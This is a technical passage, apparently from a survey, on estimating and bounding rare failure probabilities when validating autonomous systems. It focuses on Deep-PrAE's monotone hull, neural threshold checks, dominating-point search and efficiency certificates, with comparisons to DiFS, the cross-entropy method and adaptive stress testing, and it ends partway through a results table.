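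The test systems ranged from a two-dimensional function to an F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which had 1,200 random inputs. DiFS used 50,000 to 100,000 runs on each. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues report that the failures it found matched the true ones more closely, and covered them more fully, than those found by the cross-entropy method with two Gaussians or by adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for likely failures.

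Checking the failures of a simulated lunar lander took 2 billion plain Monte Carlo runs, or 520 days of sampling time. These runs also gave a failure probability of 5.6 × 10^-7. DiFS used 100,000 runs on the lander but did not estimate that probability. An importance-sampling estimate would need the density with which its diffusion model generates each sequence. Diffusion models can potentially supply this density, according to the paper, but the algorithm doesn't compute it. DiFS also trains on its retained runs without likelihood-ratio weights, so their relative frequencies need not match those under p.

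The diffusion model in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* likewise generates failures. Up to 21 per cent of its samples end in a collision, but this rate describes the generator's output and doesn't estimate how often the car would crash. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, have since tried DiFS and adaptive stress testing on a commercial truck's software, again to find failures rather than estimate their probability.

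| Method | What the tester needs from the system | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Score | Probability |
| Failure predictor (Uesato and colleagues) | Pass/fail results, including those of weaker versions | Probability |
| Neural bridge sampling | Score and gradients, or a surrogate for the gradients | Probability |
| Deep Importance Sampling | Pass/fail results | Probability |
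| State-dependent proposals | Score, and the state at every step | Probability |
| Surrogate-guided sampling | Score | Probability |
| DiFS | Score | Failing inputs only |
| Adaptive stress testing | Score, and usually the state at every step | Failing inputs only |

### Why a flexible sampler can still miss failures

A proposal distribution can miss a failure region because no distribution in its family covers the region, or because no training run reached it. Flexible samplers address the first cause. A neural network can represent two separate groups of failures, or a single thin, curved group, which a single Gaussian cannot.

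Flexible models do little to find failure regions that the sample has missed. The algorithm computes the KL divergence from the failures and near misses in its sample, so a region without any adds nothing to the sum, and nothing in training favors putting probability there. The exact divergence would be large if the proposal gave very little probability to part of the failure set, and infinite if it gave none. A flexible model may even do worse than a crude one, because it can fit the known failures so tightly that it almost never samples elsewhere, while a broad Gaussian might find a new region by accident.

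Even a region that the sample contains may get too little probability. The relative error of an importance sampler equals E_{q*}[q*(X)/q(X)] − 1, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Suppose a region holds 1 per cent of the failure probability, and the proposal's density there is e^20 times too low. The region adds almost 5 million to the relative error but only about 0.2 to the divergence, which is easy to overlook during training.

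In the earlier car example, the sudden tracking fault has a probability of 10^-6 and no near misses. A method that starts with 100,000 draws from p has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault entirely. If it does, every later round trains only on the hard-braking crashes, which are much rarer than the fault, whether the proposal is a Gaussian or a large neural network. Gradients do not help either, because the score does not rise near the fault.

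Uesato and colleagues' method has a better chance in this example because it uses information from outside the test. If an earlier version of the tracking software had the same fault once in 10,000 drives, the developer's records would probably contain it, and the predictor could learn which drives to try. The records would not help if the fault first appeared in the latest version.

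## The first stage of Deep-PrAE, which learns a region containing every failure

The samplers described so far estimate μ itself, and their estimates come out too low if they miss a group of failures. Deep-PrAE looks for an upper bound instead. Its first stage learns a region S̄ that contains the whole failure set S and usually some safe inputs as well. An input drawn from p is then at least as likely to land in S̄ as in S:

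P(X ∈ S̄) ≥ P(X ∈ S) = μ.

The second stage estimates the probability on the left by importance sampling.

To learn a region that contains every failure, Arief and colleagues require a classifier that never labels a failure as safe. It may label safe inputs as failures, although this loosens the bound. High overall accuracy is not enough. If a neural network labels 99.9 per cent of test inputs correctly but some of its mistakes are failures labelled as safe, the tester cannot tell from the error rate whether those failures make up a negligible part of μ or nearly all of it. A finite sample cannot normally guarantee that the classifier catches every failure, but a guarantee becomes possible if the tester knows something about the shape of the failure set.

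### Orthogonal monotonicity and the hull

Arief and colleagues rely on orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, every input at least as large in all coordinates fails too. In symbols, if x is in the failure set S and x_j ≤ x′_j for every coordinate j, then x′ is also in S. They define this property for inputs with no negative coordinates. The tester may first have to flip some coordinates so that larger values are more dangerous, for example by counting braking rather than acceleration as positive. The boundary of S can still have a complicated shape.

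The property also implies that if an input is safe, every input that is no more extreme in any coordinate is safe too. One safe run therefore establishes that every input is safe in the box with opposite corners at the origin and the sampled input. The union of these boxes is called the orthogonally monotone hull of T_0, the set of safe samples, and is written H(T_0).

Suppose a system has two inputs, and runs at (2, 5), (4, 3) and (5, 1) were all safe. The point (3, 2) must also be safe, because neither of its coordinates exceeds the corresponding coordinate of (4, 3). The point (4.5, 2) lies outside all three boxes, because its first coordinate is too large for the boxes of (2, 5) and (4, 3) and its second is too large for the box of (5, 1). It may well be safe, but the three runs do not prove it, so Deep-PrAE counts it as a failure.

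The outer region is everything outside the hull. No smaller region is guaranteed to contain every failure, because any input outside the hull could be a failure without contradicting the results of the runs.

Failing runs give an inner region in the same way. Suppose runs at (3, 5.5) and (5, 4) failed. Every input at least as extreme as either of them must also fail, so the probability of this inner region is a lower bound on μ. If the inputs were uniform over a 6 × 6 square, the hull would cover 17 of the 36 units of area and the inner region would cover 3. The failure probability would therefore lie between 3/36 and 19/36 (8 to 53 per cent). A further run at (4.5, 2) would lower the upper bound to 51 per cent if it were safe, or raise the lower bound to 19 per cent if it failed.

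Engineers used such bounds before anyone combined them with neural networks. In *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities Under Monotonicity Constraints* (2010), Bousquet formalised a method of this kind for slow computer models and credited the original idea to de Rocquigny. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) reports that engineers have since used the bounds to guarantee safety analyses in some industrial cases.

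### Unexplored inputs count as failures

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting in effect count unexplored inputs as safe, because a failure region adds nothing to the estimate until the sampler draws from it. Deep-PrAE instead counts an input as a failure until a safe run shows that it is safe. A poor method of choosing first-stage samples can therefore make the bound loose, but it cannot make the bound false as long as the failure set is orthogonally monotone.

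In the earlier example, a system with two standard normal inputs fails if either reaches 4, which has probability 6.3 × 10^-5. Importance sampling with a proposal centred on (4, 0) almost always gives about half of that, because it misses the failures around (0, 4). We can instead use 10,000 draws from the same proposal to build a hull. Because these inputs can be negative, each box extends without limit in the negative directions. About 5,000 of the draws are safe, and the largest second coordinate among them is typically about 3.6. Every point with a second coordinate above that value counts as failing, including all the failures that the importance sampler missed. The outer region then has a probability of roughly 2 × 10^-4, about three times μ.

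If the safe draws had never exceeded 2 in the second coordinate, the outer region would have had a probability of about 0.023, or 360 times μ. That bound would be valid but nearly useless. The tester could still see which inputs to run next, and a single safe run at (3.9, 3.9) would reduce the bound to less than twice μ.

As this run shows, the most useful safe samples are extreme ones. With standard normal inputs, the outer region includes every input with a coordinate beyond the largest safe value in that coordinate. To prove an upper bound of 10^-8, the tester needs safe runs at 5.6 standard deviations or more in every coordinate. Plain Monte Carlo would almost never draw such a run, so the first stage needs a sampler that targets dangerous inputs. Arief and colleagues say the ideal sampler would produce samples close to the boundary of the failure set. They leave to future work a scheme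 that alternates between the two stages to reduce the effort of the first.

### Why the hull alone is not enough

The simplest version of the method, which Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner, uses the region outside the hull directly. Its weakness is that the boundary's staircase shape creates many dominating points, the locally most likely failing inputs that an importance sampler must cover.

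In the small example, the region outside the three boxes has corners at (0, 5), (2, 3), (4, 1) and (5, 0). For a standard normal input distribution, only (2, 3) and (4, 1) are dominating points. A failure set with a straight boundary through the same area would have only one. With thousands of safe samples, the number of extra dominating points is much larger. In a two-dimensional illustration by Arief and colleagues, the lazy learner's region has 64 dominating points, while the real failure set has two. Each extra point raises the theoretical upper bound on the importance sampler's relative error.

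Deep-PrAE replaces the staircase with the smoother boundary of a neural network:

1. Run the system on n inputs and record whether each run fails. The inputs can come from any method, including the cross-entropy method or splitting.
2. Build the hull of the safe samples.
3. Train a neural network ĝ on all the samples. It gives each input x a score ĝ(x) between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that failure is more likely.
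4. Find the highest threshold κ̂ for which every input with ĝ(x) < κ̂ lies inside the hull.
5. Take S̄ to be the set of all inputs with ĝ(x) ≥ κ̂.

The fourth step ensures that S̄ contains every failure, however badly the network was trained, because a failing input cannot lie inside the hull and so must score at least κ̂. If the network gives even one input outside the hull a score of 0.02, the threshold cannot be higher than 0.02, and S̄ becomes very large. In the worst case, S̄ contains every input and the upper bound is 1.

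A better network allows a higher threshold and a smaller S̄. In the two-dimensional illustration, the threshold was about 0.7. But S̄ always contains everything outside the hull, so its exact probability cannot be lower than that of the lazy learner's region. The network's boundary is somewhat looser but has far fewer dominating points, which makes the probability easier to estimate.

To get the lower bound, the tester raises the threshold until every input scoring at or above it lies in the inner region. Arief and colleagues recommend using this bound to judge how loose the upper bound might be.

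### Checking the threshold

The fourth step requires proof that no input outside the hull scores below the threshold. Testing random inputs would not be enough, since they could miss an exception. Arief and colleagues instead use an optimiser to search for the worst exception. For an input x and safe samples X_1, …, X_n, they calculate

v(x) = min over i of [max over j of (x_j − X_ij)].

The inner maximum is the largest amount by which x exceeds sample i in any coordinate. It is zero or less if x lies in that sample's box. The outer minimum is the smallest of these values over all samples, so x is in the hull exactly when v(x) ≤ 0.

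For the point (4.5, 2), the largest coordinate excesses over the samples (2, 5), (4, 3) and (5, 1) are 2.5, 0.5 and 1, respectively. Their minimum, v, is 0.5, so the point is outside the hull. For (3, 2), the excesses are 1, −1 and 1, so v is −1 and the point is inside.

The optimiser maximises v(x) over all inputs that score at most κ. If the maximum is above zero, the network would label some input outside the hull as safe, so κ is too high. The tester can find κ̂ by bisection, halving the range of possible thresholds after each check.

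This optimisation is manageable because the network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output y = max(u, 0) for an input u. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so a binary variable z can specify which side applies:

y ≥ u, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u + M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz, z ∈ {0, 1},

where M is a number larger than any value that u can take. With z = 1 these constraints reduce to y = u, and with z = 0 they reduce to y = 0. The whole network becomes a set of linear constraints with some binary variables, and standard software for mixed-integer programming can solve the problem. The program also needs an upper limit on the input coordinates, so the check does not cover inputs beyond it. The tester has to set the limit high enough that those inputs have negligible probability compared with μ.

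The network needs one binary variable per ReLU. The hull adds one for each coordinate of each safe sample, or 150,000 for 10,000 samples with 15 coordinates. The hull stays the same if the tester drops any sample that lies in another sample's box. Arief and colleagues note that the tester can also drop other samples at random to save computation. This can shrink the hull, which then marks fewer inputs as safe, so the bound becomes looser but remains correct.

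### How loose the bound can be

Arief and colleagues also prove a limit on how many safe inputs S̄ can contain. They assume that the first-stage inputs are independent draws from a distribution q on a bounded region, with a density that is nowhere close to zero there. Training picks the network ĝ with the lowest average loss on these samples, and g* is the network in the same class with the lowest expected loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

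P(X ∈ S̄ but X ∉ S) ≤ [R(g*) + 2 sup|R_n(g) − R(g)|] / h(κ* − t√d·Lip(g*) − max|ĝ − g*|),

where X is a draw from q. The terms are as follows:

- R(g*) is the expected loss of the best network. It is large if the networks in the class are too simple to follow the boundary of the failure set.
- sup|R_n(g) − R(g)| is the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between the average loss on the n samples and the expected loss. It measures the risk of overfitting and tends to be larger for richer classes.
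- h(κ) is the least loss a network can incur by giving a safe input a score of κ or more. For squared loss, h(κ) = κ².
- κ* is the lowest score that g* gives to any failing input. It would be the right threshold if the network were g* and the tester knew the failure set.
- t√d·Lip(g*) allows for the gap between the hull and the true boundary. The hull may stop short by t in each of the d coordinates, which is a distance of t√d, and Lip(g*) is the fastest rate at which the score of g* can change with distance.
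- max|ĝ − g*| is the largest difference between the scores of the trained network and the best one.

The formula follows from Markov's inequality. Every safe input in S̄ has a loss of at least h(κ̂), so such inputs must be rare if the expected loss is small. The last two terms allow for a threshold κ̂ below κ*. If their sum reaches κ*, the theorem gives no useful bound.

The distance t depends on the number of samples and the dimension. For inputs in a cube of side M, with q_min the lowest density of q,

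t = 3 × [(ln(n·q_min) + d·ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (n·q_min)]^(1/d).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the hull contains every safe input that would stay safe if all its coordinates rose by t. For uniform draws from a unit cube, M and q_min are both 1. With n = 10^4 and δ = 0.05, the expression in square brackets is 0.00122. In two dimensions, t is three times the square root of this value, or about 0.1. In 15 dimensions, t is three times the fifteenth root, or about 1.9, which is longer than the side of the cube, so the theorem does not guarantee that the hull covers anything.

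The table's last two columns describe the hull and give averages for 10,000 uniform draws in the ideal case where every run is safe.

| Inputs | t with 10,000 runs | Runs needed for t = 0.1 | Share of the cube outside the hull | Samples left after dropping redundant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 6 × 10^8 | 4% | 430 |
| 15 | 1.92 | 8 × 10^23 | 91% | 9,100 |

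The poor result in 15 dimensions therefore reflects a limitation of the method as well as a weakness of the proof. Even if the system never fails, 10,000 uniform runs leave 91 per cent of the cube uncleared, because the chance that one random input is at least as extreme as another in all 15 coordinates is only 1 in 2^15, or about 1 in 33,000. For the same reason, hardly any samples are redundant, so the optimisation problem stays large.

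A sampler that concentrates on extreme safe inputs can do much better than a uniform one. But the theorem does not generally cover such samples, because samples from splitting are not independent and a Gaussian proposal from the cross-entropy method has a density that falls towards zero away from its centre. Arief and colleagues used cross-entropy samples in their tests.

Even where it applies, the theorem measures the excess under q, while the quality of the upper bound depends on the excess under p. If μ is 10^-8, including safe inputs with a total probability of 10^-5 under p makes the bound a thousand times too high, even if those inputs are a tiny share of the draws from q. Arief and colleagues explain how to convert the result from q to p by reweighting, but this can greatly enlarge the error where p has a much higher density than q. They also say that bounding R(g*) and Lip(g*) together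 is an open problem, since limiting how steep a network can be may also limit how well it can follow the boundary.

The claim that S̄ contains every failure depends on orthogonal monotonicity and the threshold check, so none of this affects it. But a tester has to use experiments, or the gap between the upper and lower bounds, to judge how tight the upper bound is.

### When monotonicity is plausible

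Monotonicity seems reasonable when every input measures how little room the system has to respond. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017), which had already used monotonicity to learn inner and outer regions, gives the example of another car cutting in ahead of the automated one. It argues that if a crash follows from a given speed, time to collision and distance, a crash will also follow when any of the three is smaller, because the automated car has less room to adjust. Reversing the sign of each input then makes the failure set orthogonally monotone.

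The assumption is harder to check when the input is a sequence of actions. For their car-following test, Arief and colleagues supported it with two-dimensional slices through the space of 15 inputs. Each slice varied two of the first five inputs and held the other 13 constant. The crashes formed a monotone region in every slice. This is useful evidence, but the slices cover at most 10 of the 105 pairs of inputs, and they cannot rule out exceptions when the other 13 inputs are held at different values. Exceptions are also to be expected for a physical reason. If the leading car brakes gently early in the drive, both cars may be slower when it later brakes hard, so extra braking in one interval could prevent a crash in another. Arief and colleagues describe the task as close to orthogonally monotone.

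The first-stage samples can also show that the failure set is not monotone, if they include a safe run that is at least as extreme in every coordinate as a failing run. Looking for such pairs needs no new runs, but the check weakens as the number of coordinates grows. Among 10,000 random inputs with 15 independent coordinates, only about 3,000 of the 50 million pairs have one member at least as extreme as the other in every coordinate, and such a pair can reveal a violation only if its less extreme member failed.

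Monotonicity fails when a system can err in two opposite ways. Suppose X is the error in the automated car's measurement of the gap ahead. If the car greatly overestimates the gap, it brakes too little and hits the car in front. If it greatly underestimates the gap, it brakes too much and the car behind hits it. Let X be standard normal, with crashes at X ≥ 4 and X ≤ −3.6, as in the earlier example of a missing dominating point. A tester who assumes that only large positive errors are dangerous might run the car at X = 3.9, find it safe, and conclude that every smaller value is safe too. The supposed upper bound on the failure probability would then be P(X > 3.9), or 4.8 × 10^-5. The true probability is 1.9 × 10^-4, about four times as high.

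The tester could repair the method here by treating positive and negative errors separately. Arief and colleagues mention a version of the definition that requires monotonicity in each quadrant around a central point. But 15 inputs have 32,768 combinations of signs, and a safe run under one combination does not show that any point under another is safe. Splitting the space also does not help if the dangerous values lie in the middle of an input's range. A pedestrian who steps into the road early may give the car time to stop, and one who steps out late may miss the car altogether, so only the times in between lead to a collision.

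The sudden tracking fault in the earlier car example also violates the monotonicity assumption. If one of the harmless acceleration patterns close to the fault is more extreme in every coordinate, a safe run with that pattern causes Deep-PrAE to label its whole box safe, including the fault. The upper bound could then fall close to 10^-8, the probability of the hard-braking crashes alone, although μ is about 10^-6. So Deep-PrAE can still underestimate without warning, but only when that assumption is wrong.

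For systems that are not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest, but do not test, training a map from the original inputs to a latent space, a new set of coordinates in which the failure set would be monotone. Their 2022 work on Deep Importance Sampling used the method again, under the name Robust Deep IS, and the guarantee still required monotonicity in the original inputs. A learned map would also need its own guarantee, because if the training data contained no example of the tracking fault, the map could place the fault among safe inputs, and a safe run would then lead the method to classify the fault as safe.

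Another possibility is to build monotonicity into the model that stands in for the system. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* lists several such models, including deep lattice networks. They can keep the learned boundary consistent with monotonicity, but the real failure set must still be monotone for the bound to hold.

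## The second stage of Deep-PrAE, which bounds the failure probability

The first stage produces a trained network ĝ and a threshold κ̂, which define the learned region S̄ as the set of x where ĝ(x) ≥ κ̂. If the failure set is orthogonally monotone, S̄ contains every failure, so its probability under p is an upper bound on μ. Computing that probability is still a rare-event problem, but it is easier than the original one because the tester has a complete description of S̄ and can use an optimiser to find its dominating points.

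### Searching for the dominating points

Arief and colleagues find these points one at a time. For a Gaussian input distribution N(λ, Σ), the search runs as follows:

1. Find the most likely point in S̄, which is the x that minimises (x − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − λ). Call it a_1.
2. Cut away the half-space that a_1 covers, which contains every x with (a_1 − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a_1) ≥ 0.
3. Find the most likely point in what remains of S̄, add it to the list, and cut away its half-space too.
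4. Repeat step 3 until nothing of S̄ remains.

The earlier example, with safe runs at (2, 5), (4, 3) and (5, 1), illustrates the search. To keep the arithmetic simple, let S̄ be the region outside the three boxes, with standard normal inputs and no negative coordinates. The most likely point is (2, 3), at a squared distance of 13 from the origin. Its half-space, 2x_1 + 3x_2 ≥ 13, includes the corner (0, 5) but not (4, 1) or (5, 0). The most likely remaining point is (4, 1), whose half-space, 4x_1 + x_2 ≥ 17, includes (5, 0). A third optimisation then proves that the two half-spaces cover all of S̄.

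The search always ends if ĝ uses rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the input space, so S̄ is a union of finitely many convex polytopes. The part of a polytope that remains after earlier cuts is still convex, so the half-space through its most likely point covers all of it. Each step removes at least one polytope, so the list cannot be longer than the number of polytopes.

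### Solving each step

Each step solves a mixed-integer program with a convex quadratic objective and one linear constraint for each half-space already cut away. The ReLUs in the condition ĝ(x) ≥ κ̂ are encoded as in the first stage's threshold check.

The solver cannot give a unit's binary variable z the wrong value. If the input u is −0.7, setting z = 1 would require the output y to be both at most −0.7 and at least 0, which is impossible, so z must be 0. If u is 2.5, setting z = 0 would require y to be both at most 0 and at least 2.5, so z must be 1.

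Other common layers fit the same scheme. Convolution and normalisation are linear at this stage and need no binary variables. A pooling unit that outputs the largest of its inputs, y = max(x_1, …, x_k), needs one binary variable per input, with M again a large number:

y ≥ x_i, y ≤ x_i + 2M(1 − z_i), z_1 + … + z_k = 1.

A classifier's final score usually comes from a logistic function, which is not piecewise linear. Arief and colleagues' implementation avoids this problem by giving the network one output for failures and one for safe inputs, and applying the threshold to the difference between the two.

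The second stage doesn't need the variables that described the hull, since the network and threshold now define the region. The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs, and the number of constraints in proportion to the number of neurons. But the time to solve the program can grow much faster than its size. A network with 20 ReLUs has up to about a million combinations of active and inactive units, and one with 200 has up to about 10^60. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but they aren't guaranteed to do so quickly.

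A larger network also tends to have more dominating points. In one test, Arief and colleagues used a system that fails everywhere outside a five-dimensional ball, so its failure set has infinitely many dominating points. The learned regions have flat faces, so they have only finitely many. The search found 49 dominating points for a network with 10 hidden nodes, 80 for one with 15 and 153 for one with 20.

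### Origins of the search

The method comes from research on the predictions of machine-learning models. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) estimated P(g(X) ≥ γ), the probability that a predictor g gives an output of at least γ when its input is random. They used the same sequence of cuts and a mixture centred on the resulting points. The predictor must be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks and random forests are, and the inputs must follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

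One application Bai and colleagues suggested was to train a network to approximate a complicated failure set and then compute the probability of the approximation. The result could be higher or lower than μ, and they gave no way to tell which. Deep-PrAE adds the hull and the adjusted threshold, which turn that approximation into an upper bound.

The two projects also use slightly different standards of efficiency. Bai and colleagues prove asymptotic optimality, which means that

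log E[Z²] / log E[Z] → 2 as γ → ∞,

where Z is the weighted output of one draw. They describe this as equivalent to a relative error that grows at most polynomially in γ, but the limit allows somewhat faster growth. If μ shrinks like exp(−γ²/2), the relative error can grow like e^γ and the ratio will still tend to 2. An efficiency certificate rules out such growth, so asymptotic optimality alone does not earn one.

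### Sampling without the simulator

Once the search has found m dominating points, the tester draws X_1, …, X_n₂ from an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on them and computes

μ̂ = (1/n₂) × [L(X_1)·1(ĝ(X_1) ≥ κ̂) + … + L(X_n₂)·1(ĝ(X_n₂) ≥ κ̂)],

where L is the likelihood ratio. The indicator records whether the network classifies the draw as a failure, not whether the system really fails. The simulator therefore does not run in this stage, and extra draws cost only an evaluation of the network. In their two-dimensional test, Arief and colleagues count 10,000 first-stage runs and 20,000 second-stage draws as one budget of 30,000 samples. That understates the method's economy, because with a slow simulator almost all of the sampling cost would come from the first 10,000.

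In the worked example, the region outside the boxes has a probability of 3.6 × 10^-5, and sampling from the mixture centred on (2, 3) and (4, 1) gives a relative error of about 21. By the normal approximation, about 8,000 draws are enough to estimate the probability to within 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The estimate also has a safeguard that black-box importance sampling lacks. Because the half-spaces cover all of S̄, no draw in it can have a weight above

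w = m × exp(−(a_1 − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a_1 − λ)/2),

which is 0.003 in the example. In the earlier two-sided example, an ordinary sample gave no sign that weights in the billions were possible. Here the tester knows the largest possible weight before drawing anything. This holds only if the search runs to the end. The same group's later test on traffic signs stopped at 100 points, which gives up the ceiling.

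For many problems, the tester can use plain Monte Carlo on the network to check the second stage or even replace it. Estimating a probability of 10^-8 to within 10 per cent needs 4 × 10^10 draws, which would take 12 minutes at the speed of Webb and colleagues' smallest network, with no search for dominating points. The search becomes necessary for larger networks or much rarer events, such as those in the two-dimensional test, where μ can be as low as 4 × 10^-24.

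### The relaxed efficiency certificate

An ordinary efficiency certificate limits errors in both directions. Deep-PrAE's estimate is deliberately too high, so Arief and colleagues define a weaker property. An estimator has an upper-bound relaxed efficiency certificate if, for given ε and δ,

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ

with a number of samples that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). It may overestimate μ by any amount, but is unlikely to fall materially below it.

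The proof that an upward-biased estimator with a small relative error earns this certificate is short. Let μ̄ be the estimator's expected value, with μ̄ ≥ μ, and let RE be the variance of one draw's output divided by μ̄². An estimate below (1 − ε)μ must also be below (1 − ε)μ̄. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ P(μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ̄) ≤ RE/(nε²),

which is at most δ when n ≥ RE/(δε²). If RE grows polynomially in log(1/μ̄), so does n. Since μ̄ is at least μ, log(1/μ̄) is at most log(1/μ), and n meets the definition.

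In Deep-PrAE, μ̄ is the probability of S̄, which depends on the first-stage samples. Arief and colleagues therefore hold those samples fixed. For any set of samples, S̄ contains every failure, so μ̄ ≥ μ and the argument above applies to the second stage. Because the bound δ holds for every set of samples, it also holds on average over them. Their statement assumes that the first-stage samples are independent, but the proof does not need this assumption, so it also works for samples from the cross-entropy method or splitting. The argument also requires a small relative error in the estimate of S̄'s probability, which the mixture theorem guarantees if S̄ meets the theorem's conditions.

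The estimate μ̂ is not a strict upper bound on μ, because it falls slightly below μ about half the time if S̄ fits the failure set closely. Dividing μ̂ by 1 − ε gives a limit that μ exceeds with probability at most δ. In the worked example, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require 42,000 draws by Chebyshev's inequality, and an estimate of 3.6 × 10^-5 gives a limit of 4.0 × 10^-5.

### How little the certificate requires

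An estimator that always returns 1 satisfies the certificate without running the system, because no probability exceeds 1. The proof also applies to it, with μ̄ = 1 and a relative error of zero.

Arief and colleagues prove that Deep-PrAE obtains its certificate with a constant number of first-stage runs, however rare failure becomes. This result guarantees that the bound remains valid, but not that it remains close to μ.

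Two testers can have the same certificate but very different bounds. Suppose a system has one standard normal input and fails when the input reaches 5.6, so that μ is about 10^-8. Each tester makes 1,000 runs and counts everything beyond their largest safe input as a failure. The first draws from p. Her largest safe input is about 3.2, so her bound is about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 times μ. The second draws from N(5.6, 1). About half of his runs are safe, and the largest safe input is typically within 0.003 of the boundary, so his bound is less than 2 per cent too high.

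The certificate is therefore a minimum requirement. It is valuable because it excludes methods that can underestimate μ without warning, but the trivial bound μ ≤ 1 also satisfies it. Deep-PrAE is more useful than that bound only because its own bound is tighter.

### Does a trained network meet the conditions?

The theorem that gives Deep-PrAE its certificate assumes that the learned region S̄, as well as the real failure set, meets the conditions of the mixture theorem. Those conditions changed between the first version of the work, which appeared at AISTATS (a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics) in 2021, and a longer paper later that year.

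| | Conference paper | Longer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Gaussian | Most light-tailed distributions |
| Shape required of S̄ | Contains a wedge of fixed size at its most likely point | Orthogonally monotone |
| Limit on the relative error a sample shows when a dominating point is missing | Of order n² | Proportional to γ |
| Test problems | 2 | 4 |

Both versions also require that the most likely point of S̄ not move away too quickly as failures become rarer. S̄ meets this condition whenever the real failure set does, because S̄ contains the failure set, so the most likely point of S̄ can't be farther away than that of the failure set.

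The conditions on shape are harder to establish. The conference version requires that the wedge not shrink as the rarity parameter γ grows. The theorem's piecewise linear case covers one fixed function with a rising threshold. But a tester who studies rarer failures trains a new network each time, and the training does not prevent the wedge from shrinking from one network to the next.

The longer paper replaces the wedge with orthogonal monotonicity, so its theorem applies only if S̄ is monotone. The region outside the hull is always monotone, so the lazy learner qualifies. The set that a neural network learns may not be monotone, because the network could score the point (1, 1) above the threshold and (1.5, 1.5) below it, as long as the second point lies inside the hull. A network whose score never falls when an input rises would meet the condition, but neither version of the algorithm enforces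 or checks this.

So the theorem does not show that every trained network qualifies for the certificate. This has limited practical effect, because the shape of S̄ affects only efficiency. If the failure set is monotone and the threshold is right, S̄ contains every failure whatever its shape, and the weights still cannot exceed the ceiling w. An awkward shape can only make μ̄ small compared with w, so that the second stage needs more draws. The relative error is at most w/μ̄ − 1, which is about 83 in the worked example. The tester can estimate this bound from the draws, and so doesn't need a theorem about what happens as γ tends to infinity.

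The other changes in the longer paper are improvements. The conference paper's limit of n² on the relative error computed from a sample is very weak, because any sample with at least one failure satisfies it. The newer limit shows that the sample would look reassuring. The longer paper also derives the tilted proposal for several input distributions. For a gamma distribution, the proposal is another gamma distribution with the same shape and its mean moved to the dominating point.

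If the input distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, the tester can search for dominating points separately for each component and combine the results. Arief and colleagues suggest fitting such a mixture when the real distribution is too complicated to tilt. If the fitted mixture replaced p altogether, any error in the fit would bias the bound, but if the tester uses the mixture only to design the proposal and keeps the true density in the weights, a poor fit affects only the variance.

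### The lower bound

For a lower bound, the tester raises the threshold until the learned region lies entirely inside the failure set, as described for the first stage, and then runs the same search and sampling on this smaller region. The corresponding certificate requires

P(μ̂ > (1 + ε)μ) ≤ δ,

again with a number of samples polynomial in log(1/μ). An estimator that always returns 0 satisfies it, and Deep-PrAE does return 0 if no first-stage run fails.

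The proof needs one more step than before because Chebyshev's inequality gives a sample size that is polynomial in log(1/ν), where ν is the probability of the inner region. If the inner region misses most of the failures, log(1/ν) may be much larger than log(1/μ). But in that case the estimate exceeds μ only if it is many times its own mean ν. This wider margin multiplies the required sample size by (ν/μ)², a reduction that more than offsets the larger logarithm.

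With probability at least 1 − 2δ, μ lies between the lower estimate divided by 1 + ε and the upper estimate divided by 1 − ε. Both ends of this interval depend on the failure set being monotone, so the guarantee does not apply when the set is not monotone.

### Using the simulator in the second stage

Arief and colleagues also test a modified version of Deep-PrAE. It uses the same mixture of Gaussians but, like Deep Importance Sampling, runs the real system on every second-stage draw. This gives an estimate of μ instead of an upper bound, and the estimate no longer includes the safe inputs in S̄, but the second stage now requires simulator runs.

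Arief and colleagues warn that this version has no efficiency certificate and could underestimate μ. If S̄ is much larger than the failure set, the mixture may concentrate on safe inputs and produce hardly any failures.

The modified version is still safer than importance sampling with an arbitrary proposal. If the failure set is monotone, it lies inside S̄, so no failure can have a weight above w. The relative error is then at most w/μ − 1, compared with w/μ̄ − 1 for the standard version. If μ̄ is ten times μ, the upper limit on the number of draws needed is also about ten times higher. The certificate cannot be obtained because nothing limits the ratio μ̄/μ in advance.

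Because of the ceiling, even a sample without failures gives an upper bound on μ. If all n draws from the mixture are safe, the rule of three implies that μ is at most 3w/n at 95 per cent confidence. In the worked example, 1,000 safe draws would give a limit of 9 × 10^-6, a quarter of the standard method's 3.6 × 10^-5. The same number of safe draws from p would give a much looser limit of 3 × 10^-3. When the simulator is fast enough, the modified version can therefore tighten the upper bound as well as estimate μ, and its safe runs can enlarge the hull for another round of training.

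## Tests of the methods on the same problems

Deep-PrAE's guarantee doesn't cover how tight its bounds are, so this has to be measured in experiments. Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE and at least one other method on each of four problems. In every problem, a larger rarity parameter γ makes failure rarer.

| Problem | Random inputs | Failure probability μ | Samples for Deep-PrAE | Other methods |
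|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional function | 2 | 4.1 × 10^-24 at γ = 1.8 | 10,000 runs, then 20,000 second-stage draws | Cross-entropy, splitting, lazy learner, plain Monte Carlo |
| Outside of a ball | 5 | About 10^-8 at γ = 4.75 | Several sample sizes | Cross-entropy |
| Random walk | 10 | Of order 10^-4 (inferred) | 30,000 over both stages | Plain Monte Carlo |
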